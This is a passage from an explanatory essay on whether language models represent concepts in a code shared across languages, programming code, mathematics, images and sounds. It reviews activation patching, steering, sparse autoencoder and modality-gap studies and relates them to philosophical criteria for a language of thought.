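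To test for an effect on the output, Wu and colleagues used true equations such as "4=1+3" and intervened at the plus sign, where the model is about to produce the 3. They added a vector for "two" minus "three", taken from English sentences. When the vector was strong enough, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in more than 90% of 846 cases. The changed digit is better evidence than the extra "+1", because a difference between two English number words lowered a numeral by exactly one. Wu and colleagues take the "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning, but the model could have added it just to complete the equation once "4=1+2" was written.

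The evidence for a common representation is more ambiguous for computer code. In a Python list such as [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], a comma functions like "and". At 6,923 such commas, Llama-2's middle layers scored "and" higher than the token that came next, and higher than "or" and "not". All three words are Python keywords, so at least that last comparison is not between an English word and a programming term.

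Wu and colleagues also changed the code that Llama-2 wrote. In Python, "range(5)" and "range(0, 5)" produce the same numbers, but only the longer version states where to start. In 159 places where a program used the short version, they added a vector for "start" minus "end" at the opening bracket. Llama-2 switched to the long version in up to 67% of cases. But "start" and "end" are also the usual names for these values in code, so the vector may not have come from a representation that the model uses for ordinary English.

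### Swapping the concept and the output language

Steering adds a vector to the network's state, whereas activation patching replaces the state. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied activation patching to translation in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31.

Each experiment used two prompts. In one pair, the source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt began with five examples of the same kind of translation. Without intervention, the model completes the target prompt with the Chinese word for "lemon".

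To change the concept, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the French word for "lemon" in the target prompt with those at the German word for "book" in the source prompt. They did this at a chosen layer and every later one. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the concept came from the source prompt while the output language remained that of the target.

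To change the language, they intervened at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and replaced the vector at one layer only. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the swap | Answer to "lemon, French to Chinese" |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the vector at the end of the prompt already contains the output language but not yet the concept, so replacing it with the vector from a source prompt changes only the language of the answer. From layer 17 on, the vector contains both, so replacing it changes both the language and the concept to those of the source prompt.

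These swaps are the stronger kind of interchangeability test because the answer follows the content of the inserted vector, but they leave two explanations open. The German and French words might produce the same "book" or "lemon" representation, which the model then expresses in Chinese. Or the model might have separate German and French codes, each with its own route into Chinese, so a German vector in a French prompt would take the German route.

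Dumas and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by averaging. They collected vectors for the same concept from five prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the mean into the prompt for translating from French to Chinese. Suppose that each vector z is a concept part plus a language part:

mean of z = concept part + mean of the language parts

Averaging the vectors preserves the concept part because it is the same in each one. The earlier pair (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with "dog" in the first coordinate and the language in the other two, has a mean of (1, 1.5, 1.5), which still has a 1 for "dog". But the vectors for "dog" in codes A and B, (1, 0) and (0, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5), which A's consumer no longer classifies as an animal.

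Averaging across languages made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word. Dumas and colleagues found no such gain when they averaged over several prompts with the same pair of languages, so the benefit came from mixing languages. They compare the mean to a majority vote. The German "Schloss", for instance, can mean a castle or a lock, but the Spanish "castillo" can only mean a castle. The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

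The averaging test rules out codes that conflict in the same coordinates, but a model could still pass it with two codes that use separate coordinates, if the components that read them are adapted to both. In the earlier network with four coordinates, the dog is (1, 0, 0, 0) from one source and (0, 0, 0, 1) from the other. The mean is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), and a component that adds the first and fourth coordinates still gets 1, as it does from either code alone.

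This explanation would be less likely if the model could use averaged vectors for more kinds of task. Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt for a definition instead of a translation. The resulting definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones the model produced from the word itself, and sometimes closer. The model can therefore use the averaged vector for at least two quite different tasks. But all the concepts were simple, and the researchers did not test words that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

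Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying features instead of whole vectors. They gave the model the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. To answer, the model needs an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. The researchers found a separate group of features for each and replaced one group at a time. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features produced a synonym, replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Most of the language-specific features were near the input and output, and the more abstract ones were in the middle.

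Some of these swaps worked only when the new features were about four times as strong as usual, and a network pushed that far beyond its normal range may behave differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the three ingredients can vary separately than that these features account for most of the normal answer.

*When Language Representations Interact*, an abstract from the machine learning conference ICML, analyzes 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models. It found stable directions for the languages that were largely separable from one another. Similar languages were the exception, with members of the same family, such as the Germanic or Romance languages, forming clusters. Intervening on one language could therefore also affect related languages.

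### Is the shared code English in disguise?

Many researchers concluded that Llama models "think in English" because their middle layers give English tokens such high scores. On this view, a model translates Chinese into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back. Alternatively, the shared code may belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others in a model trained mostly on English.

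The logit lens cannot show whether a model's shared code is English or belongs to no language, because English words could score highest in either case. Comparing models with different training data is more useful.

Wu and colleagues found the reverse of the Llama pattern in Baichuan-2, the model trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens, and the layers near the end were closer to English ones. In BLOOM, the middle layers weren't clearly closest to any one language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But BLOOM still represented English sentences and their Chinese translations with similar vectors. So a model can have a shared region that isn't closest to English, and which words the region is closest to depends on the training data.

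These models also differ in many other ways. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes a more controlled comparison, in which researchers trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They also trained a model without any English. To find features, they used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reconstructs the output of the network's MLPs from a few active features.

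They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how often it was active in each language. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of its activity in the five languages, the score is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

divided by its highest possible value, log 5. A feature that is active only in French scores 0, one that is equally active in French and German scores log 2/log 5, or 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

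In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The pattern hardly depended on the share of English, and even the model that had never seen English showed it, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, but in models with only four layers, all the layers had similar scores. A feature with a high score is active in several languages, though not necessarily for the same meaning, so the score alone is weak evidence of a common code. But because the pattern appeared even without English, it does show that the multilingual middle layers are not a by-product of English.

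English still had some influence. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The dominant language also had fewer frequently active features than the others, which suggests that the model defaults to it unless other features indicate a different language. When the researchers replaced the late features for one language with those for another, the new language's words rose in the ranking, but getting the exact word usually took further adjustments.

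Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, studied 20 open models in six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili). They counted a neuron, meaning one row or column of the model's parameters, as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the output for text in that language. They called a neuron "shared" if it was related to all six languages and "exclusive" if it was related to only some of them, so even a neuron related to five of the six would count as exclusive.

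Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Within a series such as Qwen, newer models had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and this ratio rose with performance on multilingual tests. Chen and colleagues tested how much each group mattered by switching it off and measuring perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. In the first LLaMA and in Qwen1.5, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons did far more damage than switching off the exclusive ones, often by several orders of magnitude. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

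Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought that is independent of any language. The experiment does show that all six languages depend on some of the same neurons. But a neuron could be essential to every language because it does a routine job, such as keeping the vectors at a suitable size, without representing any concept. The rise in perplexity shows only that the model's predictions got worse. If switching off a few neurons had made the model confuse the same two concepts in Thai and in French, that would be better evidence of a shared code for those concepts.

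On this evidence, the "English in disguise" view is right that the shared region of a model trained mainly on English lies closest to English words. But the sharing does not depend on English, and a code can be closer to one language than to others without being that language.

### From prose to mathematics and code

In their May preprint *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) asked whether the sharing between natural languages extends to mathematical notation and Python. They chose 18 concepts, such as the greatest common divisor and modus ponens, the logical rule that infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". They made three examples of each concept and expressed every example in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They ran the resulting 324 texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

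In the full vector space, the distances between texts depended more on their form, such as English or Python, than on the concept they described. Yuan and Su compared these distances with two schemes, one in which texts about the same concept are close together and one in which texts in the same form are close together. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.20 for concept and 0.43 to 0.53 for form. Two Python texts about different concepts therefore tend to be closer together than a Python text and an English text about the same concept.

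But a shared code could still occupy a small part of the space, as "dog" occupies only the first coordinate of the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). To look for such a part, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's vectors across all forms, so that differences between forms would mostly cancel. They then found the ten directions, out of a space of 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions, in which the 18 averages varied most.

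They next replaced the vector at the end of a text in one form with the vector for the same concept in another form, either completely or only along some directions. To measure the effect, they compared the ten tokens with the highest scores before and after the swap:

| What they replaced | Top-ten tokens that remained |
|---|---|
| The whole vector | 44–56% |
| The ten directions in which all vectors vary most | 60–74% |
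| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | about 99% |

The 90–96% that Yuan and Su emphasise is hard to interpret. Swapping ten random directions changes the output even less (last row), presumably because the network hardly uses them. A high score can therefore mean either that the inserted content was compatible or that it made no difference. Yuan and Su respond that deleting the ten concept directions does change the output, so the network uses them to some extent. However, deleting five directions that represent form changes the output more.

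The experiments behind the 90–96% figure always kept the concept the same, so they are weaker evidence of interchangeability. A more informative swap would insert a different concept and check whether the output changes to match, as Dumas and colleagues did with "book" and "lemon".

Another experiment by Yuan and Su comes closer to the strict test for a single code. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the 18 concepts from vectors in one form, then tested it on vectors in another. Its accuracy was 33% to 60%, depending on the model, against 5.6% for guessing. When they restricted the vectors to the ten concept directions, accuracy rose to between 53% and 72%. Because they had used the concept labels to find those directions, they also repeated the analysis with half the concepts left out, and the resulting directions still separated the missing concepts at well above chance. So a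 classifier trained on one form can extract a good deal of the content of another, but it also makes many mistakes.

The amount of sharing also seemed to depend on the forms involved. With swaps of the whole vector, the average overlap of the top ten tokens was as follows:

| Source → target | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| English → mathematics | 0.65–0.73 |
| English → Chinese | 0.27–0.50 |
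| English → Python | 0.16–0.22 |
| Python → mathematics | 0.14–0.35 |

Yuan and Su attribute the gap between mathematics and Python to the difference between declarative forms, which state facts, and procedural forms, which give steps to carry out. That difference doesn't seem to be the main factor, because swaps from English to Chinese did worse than swaps from English to mathematics in every model, even though English and Chinese prose are both declarative. The score depends on which tokens come next, and a Chinese text usually continues in Chinese, so the score probably measures the form of the output in part.

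The texts also differ in content. In Yuan and Su's English example of modus ponens, it rains, so the ground is wet. The Python version is a function that returns q if p is true. It doesn't mention rain, and it produces no conclusion until someone runs it. A weak match between the two might reflect this difference in content rather than a difference in the model's internal code. Similarly, Wu and colleagues avoided pairing programs with English descriptions because they found the correspondence too loose to produce similar vectors.

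### Where sharing fails

Vectors from different languages may be similar without being interchangeable. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 abstract, directly compares the two properties. The researchers had five models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, then trained two sparse autoencoders on the models' internal states. One learned only to reconstruct the states, and the other also learned to produce similar features for the same problem in every language.

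The added training made the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer. The researchers then swapped the values of the shared features between languages and measured how much the model's output changed. Greater similarity did not consistently make the features more interchangeable. The added training improved the results in Qwen but not in Gemma, and its effect varied from layer to layer in Llama and Phi.

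The extra similarity came from training the autoencoder, while the language models stayed the same. A tool trained to increase agreement, like a mapping fitted between two networks, can produce more agreement than the model uses. This counts against treating similarity as a substitute for testing interchangeability directly. Dumas and colleagues did test it directly in the translation experiments, so their results are not contradicted.

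Sharing also varies between languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the features active in Google's model Gemma-3-27B for 300 English sentences with those active for Russian paraphrases. At the best layer, 57% of the features active for either version were active for both, compared with an average of 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne then chose features that were active for a sentence in both languages and had labels describing a meaning, and tested them on the same sentence in Serbian. At the deepest of the four layers examined, they were inactive for the Serbian version 30% of the time, compared with 7% for an English paraphrase.

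Part of this gap arises because the features were chosen for responding to English and Russian. But that does not explain a result within Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, with a simple rule for converting one spelling into the other. The features failed to respond to the Cyrillic version more often, although Russian is also written in Cyrillic, which should have favoured it. Karne suggests that features work less well for forms of text that are rarer in the training data. A feature can thus be part of a code shared by English and Russian and also respond to Serbian, but unreliably.

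Script also affects what larger models can recall. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked about local facts that the training data probably contained in only one or a few languages. An English question about a Serbian monastery, for example, might require a fact that the model had read only in Serbian. They controlled for differences between models, the difficulty of the questions, and how well each model reads the language of the question. A model was then 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the original source. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the question and the source were in the same language or in languages from the same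 family.

If all languages fully shared the code in which a model stores knowledge, the script of a question would matter less. But the failure could also occur before the question reaches the shared code, since a model may store facts about a monastery and still not link them to the monastery's name in another alphabet. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues started the model's reasoning with the name as it appears in the source language. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between questions in the same script and those in a different script was 6.6 points with a similar opening that left out the name, and 4.1 points with the name. Failure to connect the two spellings explains some of the gap, but not all.

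The researchers also trained two of the models on a few hundred examples of how to work out what a transliterated name might refer to. The examples were meant to teach a way of reasoning, not the missing facts. Both models improved modestly, mostly on questions that crossed scripts, so they already had at least some of the facts but had failed to retrieve them when the name was written in the other alphabet.

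## Do images and sounds enter the same code as text?

A language model receives both English and Chinese as text tokens. Photographs and sound recordings start out as different kinds of data, and whether they end up in the same code as text depends partly on how the developers joined the modalities.

One method is contrastive training, in which one network turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known example, produces one vector for a whole image and one for a whole caption, and only compares them.

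Developers can also connect an image encoder to an existing language model through an adapter, a small learned layer. In LLaVA, the encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image, and the adapter projects these vectors into the word embedding space. The language model then processes them in the same sequence as the words. The adapter therefore translates inside the network, and if the translation were complete, images and text would share one code from that point on.

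Meta's Chameleon is a single network rather than a set of connected ready-made parts. It was trained on sequences of mixed text and image tokens from the start, so there was no finished text code for the images to enter.

Images and text are "shared" in a different sense in CLIP, LLaVA and Chameleon, and none of these senses guarantees a common code. CLIP produces image and text vectors that can be compared with each other, LLaVA puts image vectors where word vectors go, and Chameleon processes image and text tokens with the same weights throughout.

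### What contrastive training rewards

Suppose that a model like CLIP is training on three photos and their captions, and that its vectors have these cosines:

| | "dog" | "cat" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.28 | 0.152 | −0.36 |
| cat photo | 0.152 | 0.28 | −0.744 |
| car photo | −0.36 | −0.744 | 0.28 |

For each photo, the training procedure turns the scores into probabilities and rewards the model for giving the right caption a high one. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the loss, which training tries to reduce, as the average over all photos of

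−log [exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ)]

Here xᵢ is the vector of photo i, yⱼ is the vector of caption j, and all the vectors have length 1. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in score matter. The full objective also includes the reverse task, in which the model picks out the photo that matches each caption.

With a temperature of 0.1, the dog photo's three scores become probabilities of about 78%, 22% and 0.1%. CLIP's training ended with a temperature of 0.01, which would give the right caption more than 99.999%. Only the differences between scores affect the loss, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from these pairs, even though a cosine of 0.28 is low. If every number in the table fell by 0.1, the probabilities would stay the same.

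The scores in the table come from these vectors:

| | Photo | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| cat | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.48, −0.6) |
| car | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | (0, −0.8, −0.6) |

The first two coordinates are code A from the earlier example, shrunk by a fifth. The last one records only whether the vector came from a photo or a caption. As a result, the dog photo is closer to the car photo (cosine 0.36) than to its own caption (0.28). The objective never compares two photos, so it doesn't prevent this.

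### The modality gap

CLIP's real vectors show the same separation, which Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. Its image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, and their averages are 0.82 apart, out of a maximum possible 2. Liang and colleagues also found gaps in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to the start of training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of vision network, pairs of output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, even with the same network and data, so CLIP's two encoders start out apart. They report that contrastive training then preserves this distance.

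Other researchers dispute this account. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment that excluded the causes proposed until then. The gap remained at the end of training, so the paper attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several more possible causes, including insufficient training, mismatched pairs and flaws in the training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that nobody yet understands the mechanism that produces the gap.

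The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how well a model works. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew. Zero-shot performance, or how well a model classifies images just by comparing them with category names, followed a different pattern.

It matters more whether a consumer reads the coordinates that differ between photos and captions. In the three-pair example, the earlier consumer for animals reads only the first coordinate, so it works equally well on both. But a search that ranks items by similarity to the dog photo lists the cat photo and then the car photo ahead of the caption "dog".

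Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that real models resemble this example in one respect. Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. They then altered the vectors in several ways and measured the effect on three tasks:

| Change to the vectors | Classifying images by category name | Finding the caption for an image, or the reverse | Searching images and texts together |
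|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the direction | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the whole average of each modality | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The first column of results gives the change in percentage accuracy, and the other two give changes in scores that run from 0 to 1. Every change helped the mixed search, where the gap sorts candidates by modality before meaning. Most of them hurt the other tasks, because in real models captions also differ from one another along the direction of the gap. If "dog" had −0.5 in the third coordinate and "cat" had −0.7, that coordinate would contribute 0.12 more to the "dog" score than to the "cat" score for a photo with 0.6 there. Removing the offset would remove this advantage too.

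Deleting the direction also leaves vectors of different lengths, so rescaling stretches some more than others. Sharma and Saxena corrected the scores for this and recovered 95.4% of the lost performance in matching images with captions.

The modality gap therefore doesn't show that CLIP has two unrelated codes. Closing the gap doesn't produce one code either, since two sets of vectors can have the same average and still arrange their contents differently. Sharma and Saxena acknowledge that their own result concerns the averages and leaves other differences between the modalities in place.

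### Do images and text activate the same features?

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked beyond the averages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the image and text vectors of CLIP and three other models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature, they calculated the share of its activity that came from images:

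modality score = image activity / (image activity + text activity)

A feature that responds equally to images and text has a score of 0.5. Some features scored about 0.5, but almost all the activity in all four models came from features with scores near 0 or 1. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained the autoencoder for SigLIP2 from different starting points, the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the activity, came out nearly the same each time.

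The directions of the features complicate this seemingly strong evidence for separate codes. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction on its own to guess whether a vector came from an image or a text. Many of the most active directions distinguished the two very well, but a substantial number did hardly better than chance. Those directions carry almost no information about modality, even when their features respond only to images or only to text.

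Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the autoencoder, which keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input and sets the rest to zero. If dog photos score 0.52 on a "dog" direction and dog captions score 0.48, a cut-off of 0.5 will make the feature respond only to photos, although the model's own vectors are nearly the same in that direction. The cut-off can therefore exaggerate separation, unlike in the multilingual experiments described earlier, where an autoencoder trained to find agreement could exaggerate sharing.

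Features for images and text also form pairs. For example, an image feature for surfboards tends to be active alongside a cluster of text features for related descriptions, and they point in similar directions. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues multiplied how often two features are active together by the cosine between them. This score can be high whether the cosine is high or only moderate. If a pair points in almost the same direction, a consumer that reads that direction can use both, and the autoencoder has probably split one shared feature in two. If the cosine is only moderate, the model is closer to having two codes with related coordinates.

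### Pictures and sounds inside a language model

CLIP's training directly rewards similarity between images and their captions. LLaVA and Chameleon learn to predict the next token, so any similarity between their image and text vectors is a by-product. Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in LLaVA and Chameleon, and found that the vectors of matching pairs were more similar than those of mismatched pairs. They found the same for 1,000 ten-second recordings and their labels, such as "duck quacking", in the middle layers of SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio.

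As with the translated sentences, this shows that the coordinates are at least partly shared, but not that a picture of a duck produces the same state as the word "duck".

A simpler test used images of a single colour, either red, green, blue or black. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each of LLaVA's image patches to find the closest token. At the best layers, the right colour word came first for somewhat more than 20% of the patches, which is far above chance because every token in the vocabulary was a candidate. But some other token was usually closer, even though each patch contained only a colour. The prompt also asked what colour was in the image before the image appeared, so the patches may already have been contributing to an answer.

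In both LLaVA and Chameleon, patches from ordinary photographs were closer to nouns from the right caption than to nouns from an unrelated one. When Wu and colleagues matched each patch with the label of the object it showed, LLaVA still did much better with the right labels than with random ones. The evidence that patches resemble words was weaker for Chameleon, which had no ready-made text code. It did better with the right labels at only one middle layer, and that difference was not statistically significant.

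Chameleon can nevertheless use word vectors in place of image vectors. Wu and colleagues gave it images with two colours, such as red and blue. To change the red patches to green, they subtracted the output vector for "red" from the one for "green" and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the patches' vectors with the result. They then asked Chameleon which two colours the image contained.

The second colour was a control. Inserting a vector for "green" might make the model more likely to write "green" whatever the image showed, and with a one-colour image that would count as a success. Here the model had to name both the inserted colour and the one that Wu and colleagues had left unchanged, which it did in more than 80% of 48 cases at the best layer. It must therefore have kept the two colours distinct enough to report both, although it didn't have to say which colour was where.

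This tests interchangeability across modalities, and the answer changed to match the inserted content. However, the right answer still included the inserted word itself. Wu and colleagues tried questions that require reasoning about the new colour, such as naming a country whose flag has both colours, but Chameleon could not answer these even without an intervention.

The corresponding experiment with sounds avoids that problem. Wu and colleagues played SALMONN 1,000 animal sounds and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the vector for the name of a different animal minus the vector for the name of the right one (for example, "duck" minus "cat" for a cat's miaow). The more strongly they added this difference, the more the model's answer moved towards the correct answer for the new animal. Since the answer was "yes" or "no", the model had to use information about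 the inserted animal rather than just repeat its name.

Anthropic had reported a more specific case in 2024. It extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was active for the bridge's name in English, discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and a photograph of it. When Anthropic amplified the feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

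A feature that responds to both a name and a photograph is good evidence that the two share a vehicle for some content. The amplification shows that the feature affects Claude's answers to questions in text. A different experiment, such as suppressing the feature while Claude looks at the photograph, would be needed to show that Claude also relies on it to recognise the bridge.

### Different components for the same task

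If a model turned images into the code it uses for text, the same components could then process both. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3, which all have image encoders. They gave each model five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model had to count the bananas in either a picture of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana".

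For each version, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that preserves most of the model's performance. The components were MLP neurons and attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. After a correction for chance, the average overlap between the image and text versions was about 18%, the same as for two circuits of ten components that share three (3/17).

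The overlap was almost zero where the models processed the picture or the list, 12% where they processed the question, and 38% at the last token, where they produce the answer.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the codes differ, because different components can do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues therefore swapped parts of the circuits between the text and image versions. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, hardly reduced performance. But swapping the components that process the picture or the list reduced it to the level obtained with randomly chosen components.

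This experiment exchanged components instead of vectors, so it is less direct evidence about the code. Still, components chosen for their role in processing pictures could take over the later processing of text, which would be surprising if pictures and text were still in unrelated codes at that stage.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the image vectors become more similar to the corresponding text vectors from layer to layer, but the similarity peaks in late layers, after the model has moved information from the image to the question and the answer. So they ran the model a second time and inserted the image vectors from a later layer at an earlier one. Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions.

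The improvement could come from the extra processing, since the image in effect passes through some layers twice. Text gained less from the same treatment in about 79% of cases. This supports the researchers' view that the similarity to text matters, but they also chose the best combination of layers, which tends to make any gain look larger.

The adapter in these models thus does not complete the translation. Much of whatever translation occurs happens in the language model's layers.

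### Sharing the task without sharing the picture

Different kinds of input share more of the late part of the process than the early part. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) found a similar division with a different method in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They gave a model five text examples of a task, such as "Persimmon : orange" for naming a food's colour, and saved the vector at the marker before an answer. They then inserted that vector at the same point while the model processed a picture of another food, with a prompt that did not mention the task.

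They did this for six tasks with foods, animals and countries, and compared it with putting the examples in the prompt. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Image examples in the prompt | Inserted vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | not possible | 0.32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

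Without any information about the task, the models scored 0.01 or less, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.14. The inserted vector therefore contains the task in a form that the model can apply to pictures, though the model often fails. Mantis-Fuyu was trained from scratch on images and text together, so the effect does not depend on attaching an encoder to a finished language model.

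When a vision-language model was built on an existing language model, vectors from that language model worked too. LLaVA was built on Vicuna, which handles only text. When Luo and colleagues gave LLaVA the vector from Vicuna, it got 37% of the answers right, slightly more than with its own vector. Vicuna had represented the task "name the colour of this food" in a form that LLaVA could apply to a photograph.

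But the vector represents the task, not the food. In the translation experiments, researchers could move the concept of a book from a German prompt to a French one, whereas Luo and colleagues moved the instruction and left the model to process the picture itself. At the same layer, the task vectors grouped mainly by task, but the vectors of the examples still formed separate groups for images and text. This fits the circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found, which have interchangeable components for the question and the answer but separate ones for the picture.

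### Is text the common code?

One explanation for these results is that the models translate pictures and sounds into the code they already use for text. The task vectors from Vicuna and the word vectors that could stand in for colours and animals support this. The logit lens results are weaker evidence, as they were for English.

The research design also favours text, because Wu and colleagues compared images with text and sounds with text, but not images with sounds. If a model had an amodal code, its vector for a recording of a quack should match its vector for a photograph of a duck without any words, and either vector should work in place of the other.

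In models such as LLaVA, the code for text is more abstract than a string of English words, so translating a picture into that code would not simply put it into words.

If the same state represents "duck" whether the model has read the word, seen the bird or heard it quack, that state is amodal in vehicle, even if the model first learned it from text. Current evidence makes this more plausible for the later stages, where models compute an answer, than for the representations of image patches.

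A code can meet that condition and still be limited by its origin in text. A court transcript records speech and gestures in the same medium, because someone can state for the record that the witness pointed at the defendant, but it omits any gesture that nobody can describe. Similarly, a model might translate into its text code only the parts of a picture that it had already learned to represent from text, and keep a particular shade of red or the exact curve of a handle in a separate visual code. The experiments with inserted words cannot rule this out, because the colours and animals they used all have common names.

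## What would make a shared code language-like rather than picture-like?

A state that represents "duck" the same way for a word, a picture and a quack could still be as unstructured as the signal flag for the letter J. It could also be structured more like a picture, a map or a thermometer than like a sentence.

Philosophers have often treated systematicity as a sign of language-like structure, but it is not enough to show that a code is language-like. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, which suggests that the thoughts have parts that can change places. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, calls this an initially plausible mark of a language-like format. But a seating chart, which is not a sentence, also has parts that can change places.

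*The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) offers a more detailed standard, a list of six properties that make a format more or less language-like. The paper defends the language of thought hypothesis with evidence from psychology.

### Six properties of a language of thought

A format has *discrete constituents* if its complex representations have separate parts for an individual and for each of that individual's properties. The phrase "a red dog" has such parts, unlike a picture of a red dog. In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2023), a reply to 30 commentaries, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum explain that having two separate representations is not enough to meet this standard. A person's separate mental maps of Brooklyn and St. Louis, for example, are not constituents of anything. The parts have to belong to one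 complex representation and stay separate inside it. So if researchers find a "red" feature and a "dog" feature active in a network at the same time, they still need to show that the network has combined the two and that it can lose one without disturbing the other.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find this pattern in object files, the representations the visual system uses to pick out an object, follow it as it moves and store some of its properties. People can forget whether a book they saw was open or closed and still remember its colour, or the reverse. If visual memory stored an object's features as a package, as psychologists originally thought, people would tend to lose them together.

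*Role-filler independence* means that an item keeps its identity whichever role it fills, and a role keeps its identity whatever fills it. "Cats" is the same word in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A network can combine items with roles in a way that makes this hard to judge. Suppose that it represents a cat by (0.8, 0.6), as in code A, and the role of chaser by (0.6, 0.8). It could multiply each number in the first vector by each number in the second, an operation called a tensor product:

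(0.8 × 0.6, 0.8 × 0.8, 0.6 × 0.6, 0.6 × 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64, 0.36, 0.48)

The cat's vector is no longer a part of the result, but a later layer can get it back by using the role vector again:

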